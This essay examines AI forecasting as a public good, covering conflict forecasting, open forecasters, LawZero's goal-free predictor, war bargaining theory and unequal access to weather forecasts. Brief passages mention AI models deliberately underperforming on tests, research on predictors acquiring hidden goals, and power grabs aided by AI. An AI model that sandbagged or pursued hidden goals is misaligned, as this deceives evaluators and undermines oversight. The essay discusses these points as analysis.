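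Hadshar worries that checks and balances designed for human speeds may not work at AI speeds. But almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, so they have good reason to resist it. They could use forecasting tools to spot a power grab and coordinate against it, although the plotters could use the same tools. Giving several branches of government the best AI would make it harder for one of them to get far ahead of the others. Government oversight of AI companies could make a coup by a company less likely, but it could also make one by officials more likely.

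Researchers would need evidence for each link to show that the loop was operating. They could measure whether accuracy keeps rising as spending per question goes from $10 to $100 to $1,000. A fund or ministry could test whether better forecasts lead to better results by using its forecaster for a random half of similar decisions and comparing them with the rest. Researchers would then need to show that the extra money paid for more computing power, and that the group's lead over the best public forecasters grew with each round. A laboratory's rapid growth would not be enough, because the money could come from investors or from customers who use its models for other work.

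No public study seems to have found all of these links in one organisation. The tournaments suggest that money is not yet a large barrier, since hobbyists do well in them and even the best bots cost little to run on each question. But a group getting rich from private forecasts would have little reason to enter a public tournament.

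## How could machine forecasts be supplied as a public good?

Anyone with $8 can already buy an answer from a good AI forecaster, but people buy answers to their own questions and have little reason to pay for forecasts that mostly help others. For example, a forecast of whether cholera will reach a port city by March might cost $8 to make and be worth 5 cents to each of 10,000 residents. It would be worth $500 to the city, but no single resident would buy it. A company could try to charge everyone 5 cents, but its first customers could tell the rest. Once published, the forecast is a public good, because one person can read it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily stop it from spreading.

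But a forecast that helps a trader beat the market loses its value as others learn it. Private suppliers therefore have good reason to make forecasts that win money from other people, as in Hirshleifer's corn example, and much less reason to make ones that help everybody prepare.

Prediction platforms publish their probabilities, but on an uneven selection of subjects. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* that all the main platforms have too many questions about American politics. Polymarket also leans towards cryptocurrency prices, Kalshi towards sport, and Manifold towards its users' personal lives.

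Explanations are scarce too. A forecaster who earns money or prizes only for accuracy gains nothing by explaining a forecast, and doing so may help a rival. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that academics, journalists and executives often reject a bare probability because they can't see the sources and base rates behind it. Some forecasting firms explain their forecasts, but only to their clients.

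### Free forecasts of war

Researchers have published machine forecasts of armed conflict for years. *ViEWS* (Hegre, Allansson and colleagues, 2019) described a warning system meant to be as transparent as possible, open to the public and uniform in its coverage. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs the system with Uppsala University. According to PRIO's *VIEWS*, the system forecasts up to 36 months ahead, every month, the number of deaths from fighting that involves a state. It covers whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, squares of land 55 kilometres across. For 2026, PRIO reported a forecast of about 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine.

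VIEWS learns from data on past conflicts and can't answer new questions, such as whether two governments will sign a ceasefire by June. But it covers places that a commercial forecaster would soon drop, since few customers would pay for a monthly forecast for a quiet district in Chad.

Public money and grants sustain the VIEWS conflict forecasting system. One VIEWS project received $700,000 over 30 months, or $280,000 a year, from the Complex Risk Analytics Fund (PRIO, *VIEWS-PIN*, 2026). The German foreign ministry helped pay for a contest to forecast conflict deaths and estimate the uncertainty of each forecast (*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, 2024).

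Because the forecasts are public, outsiders can look for their faults. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares VIEWS with a new method on the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted that 19 map squares would each have more than seven deaths. The new method predicted 8 such squares, and there were 7. The VIEWS map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. One example picked by a rival team doesn't show which method is better overall, but nobody could have made the comparison if PRIO had sold its forecasts privately.

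### A research institute staffed by AI

In 2026 a researcher at FutureSearch proposed a much more ambitious service. In a tournament or market, hundreds of forecasters may read the same articles and answer the same question separately. The researcher would instead have AI systems divide a hard question into parts, as a research team does, and put most of their effort into the parts that matter most. They would store their findings, recheck them for mistakes and contradictions, and reuse them in later forecasts. The systems would also do much work besides forecasting, such as compiling data, studying influential people and debating disputed claims about the present.

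A reader who doubted a forecast could trace it to the original sources and see which searches for contrary evidence had found nothing. The code would be public, and grants would pay for the work on the understanding that the funder wanted only the truth.

Private advice could in principle help the same decision-makers, but people don't look for evidence against a plan they have staked their reputation on. The researcher thinks they are more likely to come across that evidence if it is public. Many people may also get these forecasts from chatbots, which draw on public information.

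The researcher spent a few days building a trial version. It started with twelve broad questions about AI, such as whether AI will lead to extreme concentration of wealth and power. A program broke these into narrower questions, and then into precise ones that events could settle. The researcher picked the three most promising for each broad question, 36 in all, and a model divided each into a set of ten research questions. For the five most interesting sets, AI agents researched all ten questions, another agent looked for anything missing, and a simple prompt turned the findings into a probability. One of the five forecasts was about whether a Western AI laboratory would confirm by the end of 2027 that a model had deliberately underperformed without being told to.

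The researcher scored the AI out of 10 on five tasks, where 10 meant ready to use and 5 meant that it would need a lot of custom engineering. It got 9 for finding important questions, 7.5 for dividing forecasts into research questions, 7 for the research itself, and 6.5 each for turning broad questions into precise ones and for forecasting from the evidence. It often asked about outdated models or set deadlines that were too soon. On the question about underperforming models, it gave too much weight to British government testers having found no natural case in about 3,000 records, and too little to how models might change in two years.

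These marks are one person's impressions of their own program's best work, which that person selected. Nobody could yet score the five forecasts. Still, the trial suggests that choosing useful questions may be less of an obstacle than expected.

A shared store of findings could also spread mistakes. If 500 forecasts rely on one wrong finding, the error affects all 500, and averaging them won't remove it. Debate and rechecking might catch the bad finding, but the trial did not test a store of this kind.

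### Forecasts on request

Forethought proposes a tool that would answer ordinary users' questions about the future, such as "How good will UK AI be in 2 years?" It would turn each question into several precise ones, forecast those and combine the results into a readable answer. It would also explain how the precise questions might differ from what the user meant, and warn about subjects on which its record was poor.

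A companion tool would let users describe a plan and simulate how it might unfold. Language models would play the people and governments involved, while another model decided the results of their choices. After hundreds of runs, the user would get a summary of the likely outcomes and turning points. These scenarios would be much harder to check than forecasts, since nobody can score a scenario set in 2030 until that year, and any bias in the model deciding the results would distort every run. Forethought also sketches a tool that would analyse public records to show who stands to gain from an event in the news.

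One reader of Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, who had worked on scenario planning, objected that the main benefit of such planning often comes from getting officials into a room to think about the future. If officials get four finished options from a computer, they may become worse at imagining others. This objection applies less to simple forecasts, which officials can bring to the discussion.

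### Giving away the forecaster

A supplier can also release the forecaster itself. Chandak and colleagues built one that is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They used a language model to write three questions about each of about 248,000 news articles. Another model discarded questions that the article didn't clearly answer and removed hints that gave the answer away. About 52,000 of the 745,000 questions remained.

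The team then trained an open-weight model, Qwen3, on these questions. For each question, the model named an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and gave a probability *q* that it was right. Part of its reward was 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. Honest probabilities earn the most under this rule, and they earn *q*² on average. But raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075 to the average, so this rule does little to encourage better guesses on hard questions. The team therefore also rewarded correct answers. If a correct answer earns one extra point, the same improvement adds another 0.05. When correctness was the only thing rewarded, calibration got worse.

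*OpenForecaster* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, offers its code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Its model was competitive with much larger commercial ones on questions from May to August 2025, after its training data ended. However, somebody still has to keep supplying the model with new questions. Reuters and the Associated Press block the free news archive that the team used, so a company that pays for news can give its forecaster better material.

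Free code doesn't always make forecasts free. The best open-source bot in Metaculus's spring tournament takes the median of several leading models' answers. Anyone may copy the bot, but they must pay to run those models on every question.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who founded the non-profit LawZero, wants to build a forecaster with no goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would produce theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. If it reads a web page that says the Earth is flat, it should learn that somebody wrote this and look for reasons why.

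This design could help with forecasts that change what happens. Users could ask for the probability of an event in a world where nobody ever sees the answer. In the earlier food shortage example, the forecast would be 80%, the chance if the government does nothing.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, training is extremely unlikely to give such a predictor dangerous hidden goals. The main reason is that training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. The argument does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The predictor's owner could still keep the best forecasts private or change them before publishing.

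LawZero thinks AI should be a global public good, and *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) argues for managing it as one. This seems to mean developing AI safely for everyone's benefit, which is broader than the economic definition. Bengio and colleagues would withhold some answers, using a second copy of the machine to check whether revealing a forecast could do harm, for example by swaying an election. Whoever wrote the rules for that check would have considerable power over what the public could learn.

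So far, Scientist AI is mostly a theory. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in April 2026, Bengio said he hoped a coalition of countries would develop advanced AI together and share the benefits. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. Critics also think Scientist AI may come too late to matter.

### What each way of supplying forecasts would equalise

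These proposals would get forecasts to people in different ways. The table is inferred from how each would work, since nobody seems to have compared them in practice.

| Way to supply forecasts | Inequality it removes | Inequality it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the forecasts | Everyone can see the same probabilities at once | The publisher picks the questions, and some people hold better private forecasts |
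| Open the tool | Anyone can ask their own questions and inspect the method | Users differ in computing power, private data and skill |
| Subsidise access | Poorer users can afford to ask | The supplier can limit use, read the questions and keep its best model back |
| Publish after a delay | Outsiders can check the record and learn from the reasoning | Early readers can act first |

None of these gives people the money or freedom to act on a forecast, which affects who benefits. Rival states might also use the same forecast against each other.

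At the $8 a question that Alexander paid in July 2026, 10,000 questions a week would cost $80,000, or about $4.2 million a year. That would pay for about 50 questions on every country, with new answers each week. These figures leave out the staff who would choose the questions, check the answers and get people to read them. Deeper research would cost more. If each of the ten parts in the FutureSearch trial cost $8, and so did the search for gaps, one forecast would cost $88 and the same budget would cover about 900 forecasts a week.

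The $4.2 million would subsidize one question a week for each of 10,000 people. If the supplier published the answers instead, anyone could read all 10,000 answers each week. Publishing is therefore better for questions that many people share, such as whether a war will spread, while subsidies suit questions that matter to one town or charity. According to Alexander, FutureSearch already subsidizes questions on a small scale by giving new users $20 in credits.

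A company could sell early access to its forecasts and release them all to the public later, which would help pay for the work. The delay would do the most damage to short-term forecasts. A shipping firm can't use a month-old forecast of whether a strait would close last week, but a forecast about 2040 loses little value in a month. To prove that it hadn't changed the forecasts before release, the company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each one on the day it was made.

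Sponsors could also pay for better prediction markets. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* describes 100 hypothetical questions about AI on Polymarket, each with $1 million of liquidity. If a sponsor had to set aside the full $100 million and could otherwise have earned 4% interest on it, the markets would cost $4 million a year, plus any losses to better-informed traders. An AI service could answer 10,000 questions a week for about the same money. The advantage of a market is that people wouldn't have to trust a single supplier. Alexander expects markets to stay useful because people will need some way to choose between AI forecasters that disagree or may be biased.

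### Objections

Free forecasts would also help people with bad intentions. *Early-warning Forecasting Center*, a proposal for a group that would warn of pandemics and other crises, argues against making every forecast public by default. A publisher can leave out dangerous questions, such as which army units would stay in their barracks during a coup, but someone who releases an open tool can't control what people ask it or take it back. Bengio and colleagues also warn that hostile actors could turn a harmless predictor into an agent that pursues goals.

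For now, withholding forecasts would do little to stop a determined plotter, who can buy similar ones for $8, and publishing them could warn the plotter's targets. This argument for publishing would fail if the public forecaster became much better than anything on sale. The supplier would then do better to publish selected answers and keep the forecaster itself closed.

Funders could also steer a public service towards their own concerns. According to Fortune (2026), LawZero's backers include the Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *FutureSearch benchmark for language model forecasting* records that it also recommended $606,600 for FutureSearch to build a free public benchmark. There is no sign that Coefficient Giving tried to influence either project's results, but a field with so few large funders is vulnerable to their preferences.

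A funder, like the company that published only its worrying forecasts, could mislead readers without changing any probabilities, for example by paying for far more questions about AI's dangers than about its benefits. Open code would not reveal this. Having funders who disagree with one another would help, as would drawing some questions at random from public suggestions. VIEWS largely avoids the problem by asking the same questions about every place it covers.

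People may also trust the forecasts too much. Hatch already thinks excitement about AI forecasting far exceeds the evidence. A popular public forecast would also lead many people to make the same mistake at the same time. If 20 grain importers use separate forecasters, and each forecaster fails badly one year in ten, about two importers are misled in a typical year. If all 20 rely on one such forecaster, all of them are misled in the same year, one year in ten. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a country can cope with two importers failing at once much more easily than with 20.

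A public service could reduce this risk by publishing forecasts from several models and showing where they differ. Forethought also wants suppliers to publicly disclose which subjects their systems forecast badly. *Request for proposals*, a funder's call for work on AI forecasting, invites tools that explain the reasoning behind a forecast. Explanations would help careful readers find mistakes, though a fluent explanation could also make a weak forecast more convincing.

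Finally, free forecasts might leave companies with less reason to build better forecasters, because a company such as FutureSearch would find it harder to charge for answers that anyone could read for free. The lost income would be limited, since companies would still pay for answers about their own plans, and the big laboratories would keep improving their models for other customers. Prizes could replace some of the lost income. Metaculus's spring tournament attracted 111 outside bots with a prize pool of $50,000, or about $450 per bot, although many of their makers must have had other reasons to enter. A public service could also buy its 10,000 weekly answers from competing companies, giving more of the work to those with the best scores. This would pay forecasting companies up to $4.2 million a year.

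## Would equal access to forecasts among states make them safer?

A public forecasting service could also serve governments that might go to war with each other. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) discusses the historian Geoffrey Blainey's 1973 claim that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". If Blainey was right, a forecast that both nations trusted could remove a common cause of war.

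War is expensive, so two states that knew how a war would end could agree on that result in advance and save the cost of fighting. Suppose they dispute a province worth 100 to each. The winner of a war would take all of it, and fighting would cost each side 5. If each gives itself a 60% chance of winning, each expects to gain 55 from a war (60 − 5) and will refuse to settle for less. Their demands add up to at least 110, so no division of the province satisfies both. If both accept a forecast that gives each side a 50% chance, each expects only 45 from a war, and they can settle on any division that gives each side between 45 and 55.

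Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would do damage worth 5 to each. A deal is possible whenever their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 110%. If the damage to each side is 20, the limit rises to 140%. Shared forecasts should therefore help most when leaders expect a war to do little damage.

The two sides can reach a deal even if the forecast is inaccurate. If both wrongly believe that the first has a 70% chance of winning, they can agree that it takes between 65 and 75. But the second side then gives up about 20 more than it would with an accurate forecast, so whoever runs the forecaster could influence how the two states divide the province.

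### Why rivals disagree about the odds

Fearon gives three reasons why two governments might both expect to win. Nationalism or wishful thinking may make leaders overconfident. War is also so complicated that analysts with the same facts can reach different conclusions. And each side has secrets that would change the other's estimate. A shared forecaster should help most when analysts disagree about the same facts. It might also restrain an overconfident leader who listened to it, but it can't correct for secrets it doesn't have.

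In 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win a war with Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. The Japanese had a much better intelligence service, and they knew how much their untested army had improved over the previous decade. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked and won. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't have prevented the war by telling Russia what it knew. The Russians would have had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of Japan's army, and revealing the war plan could have ruined it.

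An AI forecaster that used only public sources would probably have agreed with the European observers. Both governments would then have had equal access to an inaccurate forecast, but only Japan would have known how inaccurate it was.

In principle, a neutral forecaster could collect rivals' secrets in confidence and publish only the resulting probability, but it would need some way to check what governments told it. Each would be tempted to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal. Fearon shows that, in a simple model of bargaining, statements about strength or resolve are uninformative if states lose nothing by making them, because weak states would make the same claims as strong ones.

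Some theorists doubt that mutual optimism can lead rational states to war. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, make an argument similar to the one about Gita and Hal's bet. A state whose rival is also willing to fight should suspect that the rival knows something it doesn't, and lower its estimate of its own chances of winning. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that this result depends on the unrealistic assumption that either side can impose peace on a rival that would rather fight.

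In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, one state makes a final offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. Suppose a strong opponent would win 70% of the time and a weak one 30%, and war again costs each side 5. An offer of 65 satisfies even a strong opponent and leaves the first state with 35. An offer of 25 satisfies only a weak opponent. It leaves the first state with 75 if the opponent accepts, but with an expected 25 if the opponent is strong and fights. The low offer is the better choice unless the first state is at least 80% sure that its opponent is strong. A shared forecast that raised its estimate from 50% to 75% would not change its offer, but one that raised it to 85% would lead it to offer 65, which would prevent the war.

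War can also start when both sides agree on the odds but don't know how much the other is willing to suffer. Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 100, and both accept a forecast that each has a 50% chance of winning a war over it. The first state doesn't know whether a war would cost its rival 5 or 25, which are equally likely. If it demands 55, the rival will always give in. If it demands 75, the rival will give in half the time and fight the other half, and fighting is worth 45 to the first state. The larger demand brings in 60 on average, so the first state makes it and accepts a 50% risk of war.

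To avoid this war, the first state would need to know whether its rival would fight if it made a particular demand. AI has so far been worse at such conditional forecasts than at other kinds. Germany needed one in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister said that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German secretary of state had already dismissed such warnings as "blustering". Germany might have found a good AI forecaster more convincing than the minister, who had a reason to bluff.

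### When agreement makes war more likely

An accurate forecast can cause a war if it shows that one side will soon weaken. Suppose the province yields 100 a year for ten years, and a war would cost each side 50 in total. One state has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but both sides accept a forecast that its chance will fall to 20% next year and stay there.

If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 450 (half of 1,000, minus 50). If it waits, its rival can offer it at most 100 this year. After that, the rival needs to offer only enough to prevent a war, which is 130 over the remaining nine years (20% of 900, minus 50). Peace is worth at most 230 to the declining state, so it attacks.

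Both states would do better to split the income equally, which would give each 500 over the ten years. But the rising state can't commit to keep sharing once it is stronger. As Fearon points out, the declining state attacks because it expects a bad peace later, not an invasion. If neither side had foreseen the decline, they could have settled this year.

If both sides can see the forecast, the rising state has a chance to respond. Fearon notes that it may benefit from giving up some of its new strength, if it can do so reliably. In this example, it could prevent the war by giving up enough, perhaps an important mountain pass, to leave its rival with about a 45% chance of winning from next year. If only the declining state had the forecast, the rising state wouldn't know it needed to do this. But if only the rising state had it, there might be no war at all, because the declining state would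 see no reason to attack. In that case, equal access would be more dangerous than leaving the forecast with the rising state alone.

Agreeing on a forecast can also be dangerous when attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose both states accept a forecast that whichever attacks first has a 60% chance of winning. Each can then expect 55 from attacking, and no division of the province can give both of them that much. The numbers are the same as in the first example, but now neither side is mistaken. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare, and finds no sign that European leaders reasoned this way even in 1914. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes war more likely by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

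Pruet and colleagues warn that a better understanding of the world can encourage aggression by making leaders confident that they would win. It can also expose gaps in a country's defences. They think poor awareness is dangerous too, because it can make a state fear an attack and strike first. Suppose two states have split the province equally because both thought they were evenly matched, and a new public forecast gives one of them an 80% chance of winning. That state can now demand between 75% and 85% of the province. The other may give in to avoid a war, but its citizens would probably not feel safer after losing territory. If nationalism or pride prevents it from giving in, the forecast may lead to war.

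Forecasts of AI progress could have similar effects. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state behind in AI has little reason to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but more reason if a rival is about to gain a sudden and decisive advantage. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that uncertainty about who will win encourages rivals to cooperate. A state that became sure it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly including using nuclear weapons. A very good shared forecast could remove this uncertainty. For now, forecasters have such a poor record on AI progress that a government would be reckless to start a war over their predictions.

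### Satellites for everyone

Governments have tried to share other kinds of strategic information. When only the United States and the Soviet Union had advanced spy satellites, the French government (1978) proposed a United Nations agency that would use satellites to monitor disarmament agreements and investigate disputes. The agency would first analyse pictures supplied by the two superpowers, then receive data directly from their satellites, and finally operate its own. A government that suspected another of breaking an agreement could only ask for an investigation, and the agency would need the suspect's consent unless the Security Council acted.

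*Peacekeeping Satellites* (Dorn, 1987) reports that 121 countries voted to study the idea and none voted against, but the United States and the Soviet bloc abstained. The United States called the agency "neither feasible nor desirable". It expected disputes over who would control the data and pointed out that experts often need many other sources to interpret a satellite picture. Canada doubted that the most advanced countries would reveal everything they could do. The agency still didn't exist when Hashimoto (1994) called for a new version that would also use civilian satellites.

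A shared forecasting service would face some of the same objections, but it would depend less on the superpowers. In 1978, taking pictures from orbit required a satellite. Today a small country can buy forecasts from a start-up or run an open-weight model, though it may lack the best model and the secret data that a superpower has.

Satellite pictures became widely available even though the agency failed. News outlets used pictures from American and French civilian satellites to show the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Robert Wilson (2021) cites an American Air Force report that found that 38 countries had reconnaissance or remote-sensing satellites by 2018.

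Reconnaissance satellites seem to have made serious conflict less likely. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, studied disputes between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2010. They found that disputes with many casualties were significantly rarer when either country had reconnaissance satellites, and especially rare when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they say the pattern holds after accounting for military power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. Countries with spy satellites may still differ from others in ways that are hard to adjust for, so the satellites may not be the only cause.

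In Early and Gartzke's explanation, a country planning an invasion knows that satellites are watching and that it will struggle to achieve surprise. But when a spy discovers a weakness, the victim could fix it if it found out, so the spy's government is tempted to keep the discovery secret and use it in an attack. By analogy, a private forecast that an enemy's defences will fail encourages an attack, while publishing the forecast gives the enemy a chance to repair them. This is a good argument for making some military forecasts public, but only if the defender can act before the attacker does.

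The comparison has limits, because states can agree on what a picture of tanks at a border shows more easily than on how likely the tanks are to cross it. The doubts about American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 showed this difficulty.

### Sharing data by agreement

Countries adopted the UN General Assembly's *Principles relating to Remote Sensing of the Earth from Outer Space* (1986) without a vote, so in that respect the principles went further than the French proposal. Under Principle XII, a country should have access to satellite data about its own territory as soon as they exist, at a reasonable price and without discrimination, and to any available analysis of those data on the same terms. Under another principle, countries should pass on useful information about natural disasters as soon as possible.

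But the UN General Assembly applied these principles only to satellites used to manage natural resources and land or to protect the environment. They don't cover military spying, and Principle XII gives a country no right to see pictures of its neighbour. A similar rule for forecasts might require a rich country that foresaw a drought in Chad to tell Chad's government, but it wouldn't require anyone to warn Chad that a neighbour was planning to invade.

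The network that monitors the 1996 nuclear test ban comes closer to equal access on a military subject. Its stations detect ground vibrations, ocean sound, pressure waves in the air and radioactive particles, and the network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. All member states can get the data. The organisation that runs the network also provides analysis, but each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

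A forecasting service could copy this arrangement by sharing its sources and reasoning and letting governments draw their own conclusions. Rivals might accept such a service more readily, although countries with more computing power could do more with the same material. Forecasts would still be harder to share than test-ban data. Several countries can check whether an explosion has happened by examining the same vibrations, but a forecast of war depends on intentions that governments have reasons to hide, and publishing the forecast may change those intentions.

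Some recent proposals would help rivals assess each other's AI, such as Pruet and colleagues' measures of national computing power. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* suggests ways for countries to verify facts about each other's weapons without seeing sensitive details. This would help because, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes, outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite pictures but can't easily tell which algorithms it is running or what the resulting AI can do. None of these proposals would have rival states share forecasts. Still, a verification system might be a useful first step, because it would give a shared forecaster facts that both sides could trust.

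### Is equal access fairer?

In its reply to the French proposal, which appears in the United Nations' *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979), Austria made two arguments for sharing satellite data. The first was largely about fairness. Nuclear weapons threatened every country, but almost none could observe them, and Austria thought this caused much of the distrust between states. The second was about safety. Austria argued that an independent agency might prevent a nuclear war started by mistake, because a government in a crisis could misread its own data if it already expected the worst of its enemy.

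Sharing forecasts could make negotiations fairer without making war any less likely. Suppose a weak state has a 20% chance of winning a war over the province but thinks its chance is only 10%. It will accept an offer of 5 (10 − 5), and a stronger rival that knows this will offer no more. If the weak state sees an accurate forecast, it will hold out for 15 (20 − 5). There is no war in either case, but the weak state gets three times as much.

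Most negotiations between states are about matters such as fishing rights, tariffs and debts, and carry little risk of war, so the danger of provoking an early attack hardly applies. A poor country that doesn't know what the other side would accept may agree to a bad deal, like the seller in the land example whose buyer knew the lowest acceptable price. The case for equal access is therefore stronger for forecasts of harvests, prices and trade talks than for forecasts of battles. Equal forecasts still wouldn't make countries equally powerful, because one that desperately needs a loan may have to accept bad terms even if it knows exactly what the lender would be willing to offer.

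Any supplier that promises equal access will also have to decide whether to keep supplying aggressors. According to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, Iraq was buying satellite pictures from France when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. France then stopped selling them, which gave the United States a temporary monopoly on such pictures and helped it win the Gulf War. Few people would say that France should have kept supplying Iraq to be fair. But a supplier that can cut off an invader can also cut off a country that is merely in a dispute with the supplier's government. A country that fears this could run an open-weight forecaster on its own computers, but then nobody could take the forecaster away if that country invaded another.

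## Do free forecasts benefit everyone equally?

National weather services exchange observations across borders, and many publish free forecasts. But the accuracy of these forecasts depends heavily on where a person lives. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Linsenmeier and Shrader that temperature forecasts made seven days ahead in rich countries are more accurate than those made one day ahead in poor countries.

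### Why poor countries get worse weather forecasts

AI has greatly reduced the computing power needed to make a weather forecast. Some researchers say this will democratise forecasting, but Mozaffari and colleagues argue that it could widen the gap instead. Their paper draws on other people's research and contains no new measurements.

Most of the leading AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with the output of a conventional weather model. ERA5 has no gaps, but it relies more on the conventional model where there are few weather stations. Its rainfall figures come largely from that model's physics, even where there are many stations. In the Amazon, ERA5 misses some effects of deforestation because it uses fixed maps of land use. An AI trained on ERA5 can learn such errors as if they were real weather.

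Models are usually trained to minimise average error, which also favours places with plenty of data. Suppose a developer can cut the error by 0.2 degrees at 90 well-observed places or by 1 degree at 10 poorly observed ones. The first option lowers the average error across all 100 places by 0.18 degrees and the second by only 0.1, so a developer judging by the average will choose the first. Something similar may already have happened at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Its AI model is more accurate overall than its leading conventional one, but richer and more densely populated regions have gained the most.

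A poor country can run a finished model cheaply, but it would struggle to train one for its own floods and droughts. National computing centres and a few companies, including Google DeepMind and Huawei, develop nearly all the leading models. Even an excellent storm forecast may do little good for a family without a solid house to shelter in. Mozaffari and colleagues want developers to give more weight to errors that affect many or vulnerable people, and funders to pay for more weather observations.

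AI forecasters that answer questions about politics and prices could have the same weakness. They learn from what people publish, and people publish far more about American elections than about Chadian ones. A ministry in Chad could therefore get worse answers to its own questions than one in Washington, even if both have the same free access. Nobody seems to have measured this gap.

### El Niño and Peru's fishing industry

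In 1997 and 1998 a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, disrupted Peru's anchovy fishery. About 200,000 people in Peru worked in jobs connected to fishing, and in much of the 1990s the country caught more than a tenth of the world's fish. Scientists had predicted the El Niño, and their forecasts spread around the world through the internet, workshops and the press. Broad, Pfaff and Glantz (2002), in *Effective and Equitable Dissemination of Seasonal-to-Interannual Climate Forecasts*, describe what happened to those forecasts in Peru, drawing on fieldwork and archival research there from 1996 to 1999.

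Company managers got the free forecasts over the internet, but many union leaders didn't. The leaders said that with the forecasts, they could have warned their members about layoffs. At least one firm reported firing workers because of a forecast, which those workers may never have seen. Radio broadcasts would have reached the unions, but broadcasting costs more than putting forecasts online.

Even people who saw the forecasts could lose out if others understood them better. Small-scale fishers had the right to fish close to shore, where anchovies gather early in an El Niño, and they sometimes sold that right to industrial companies. Suppose the right is worth $100 in a normal season and $300 if the anchovies come close to shore. A fisher who gives this a 10% chance values the right at $120. A company that has read the forecast correctly gives it a 70% chance and values the right at $240.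 If they agree on $130, the fisher expects to gain $10 but on average loses $110 to the company, because the right is really worth $240.

Broad and colleagues conclude that someone who cared most about small-scale fishers might have a case for withholding the forecast if nobody else was publishing one. But many others were publishing forecasts in Peru, so a supplier who stayed silent would have left the fishers with worse ones. It made more sense to compete for the fishers' attention and teach them to interpret probabilities. The same applies to AI forecasts now that anyone can buy one for $8.

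Many people also had reasons to distort the forecasts. Some firms were waiting for bank loans and didn't want to draw attention to a severe El Niño, while others were deep in debt and wanted the government to declare an emergency so they could avoid foreclosure. Government scientists were poorly paid and could earn money as consultants, which gave them a reason to keep their best information for clients. Some citizens who called public institutions with questions learned that they could hire the scientist to learn more.

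On 8 January 1998, one major newspaper reported that El Niño might be ending. The next day, another reported that the worst was still to come. Some banks lost confidence in all the forecasts and stopped lending. In later focus groups, many people said they would have acted differently if they had believed any of the predictions.

The fieldwork doesn't show how much money each group gained or lost. The forecasts were also never very good for Peru's coast. They were most accurate for distant parts of the Pacific, and they predicted sea temperatures rather than fish. A better forecast might have helped more people, but it would also have been more valuable to the companies that knew how to use it.

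### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Telangana gives much stronger evidence that forecasts can help people with little money. In *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) tested a forecast of when the 2022 monsoon would begin. An early monsoon lengthens the growing season, which particularly suits valuable crops such as cotton. Farmers have to decide how much to plant before they know when the rain will come, and some expected it up to four weeks earlier than others.

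Farmers had few good forecasts to choose from. The only widely available long-range forecast of the monsoon's arrival was for Kerala, and the monsoon's arrival there has little to do with when it reaches most of India. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, fewer than 10% of the farmers got weather information from the government or its farm advisers, and most relied on other farmers.

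The researchers randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered a forecast from Germany's Potsdam Institute, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon, and 100 to be offered neither. They followed about five households in each village. The forecast came about 40 days before the monsoon and was right about 73% of the time in tests on past years. The researchers asked farmers to bid for it, so it was not quite free, but they set the prices so low that nearly everyone willing to pay anything got it. More than 85% of the farmers took it.

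The researchers measured beliefs by asking each farmer to distribute ten beans among two-week periods according to how likely the monsoon was to arrive in each. A few weeks after the forecast, farmers' beliefs were about 26% closer to the true date in the forecast villages than in the villages with no offer. The forecast was for an average year, which was bad news for farmers who had expected an early monsoon and good news for those who had expected a late one.

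The table compares farmers in the forecast villages with farmers elsewhere who started with similar beliefs. The last column comes from an earlier version of the study, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2024). That column shows an index of food and other consumption, assets, livestock and savings, measured in standard deviations (the typical difference between one household and the average).

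| What the farmer had expected | Land planted | Spending on the farm | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early monsoon | −22% | −9% | +0.14 |
| An average monsoon | −3% | −4% | 0.00 |
| A late monsoon | +21% | +31% | +0.05 |

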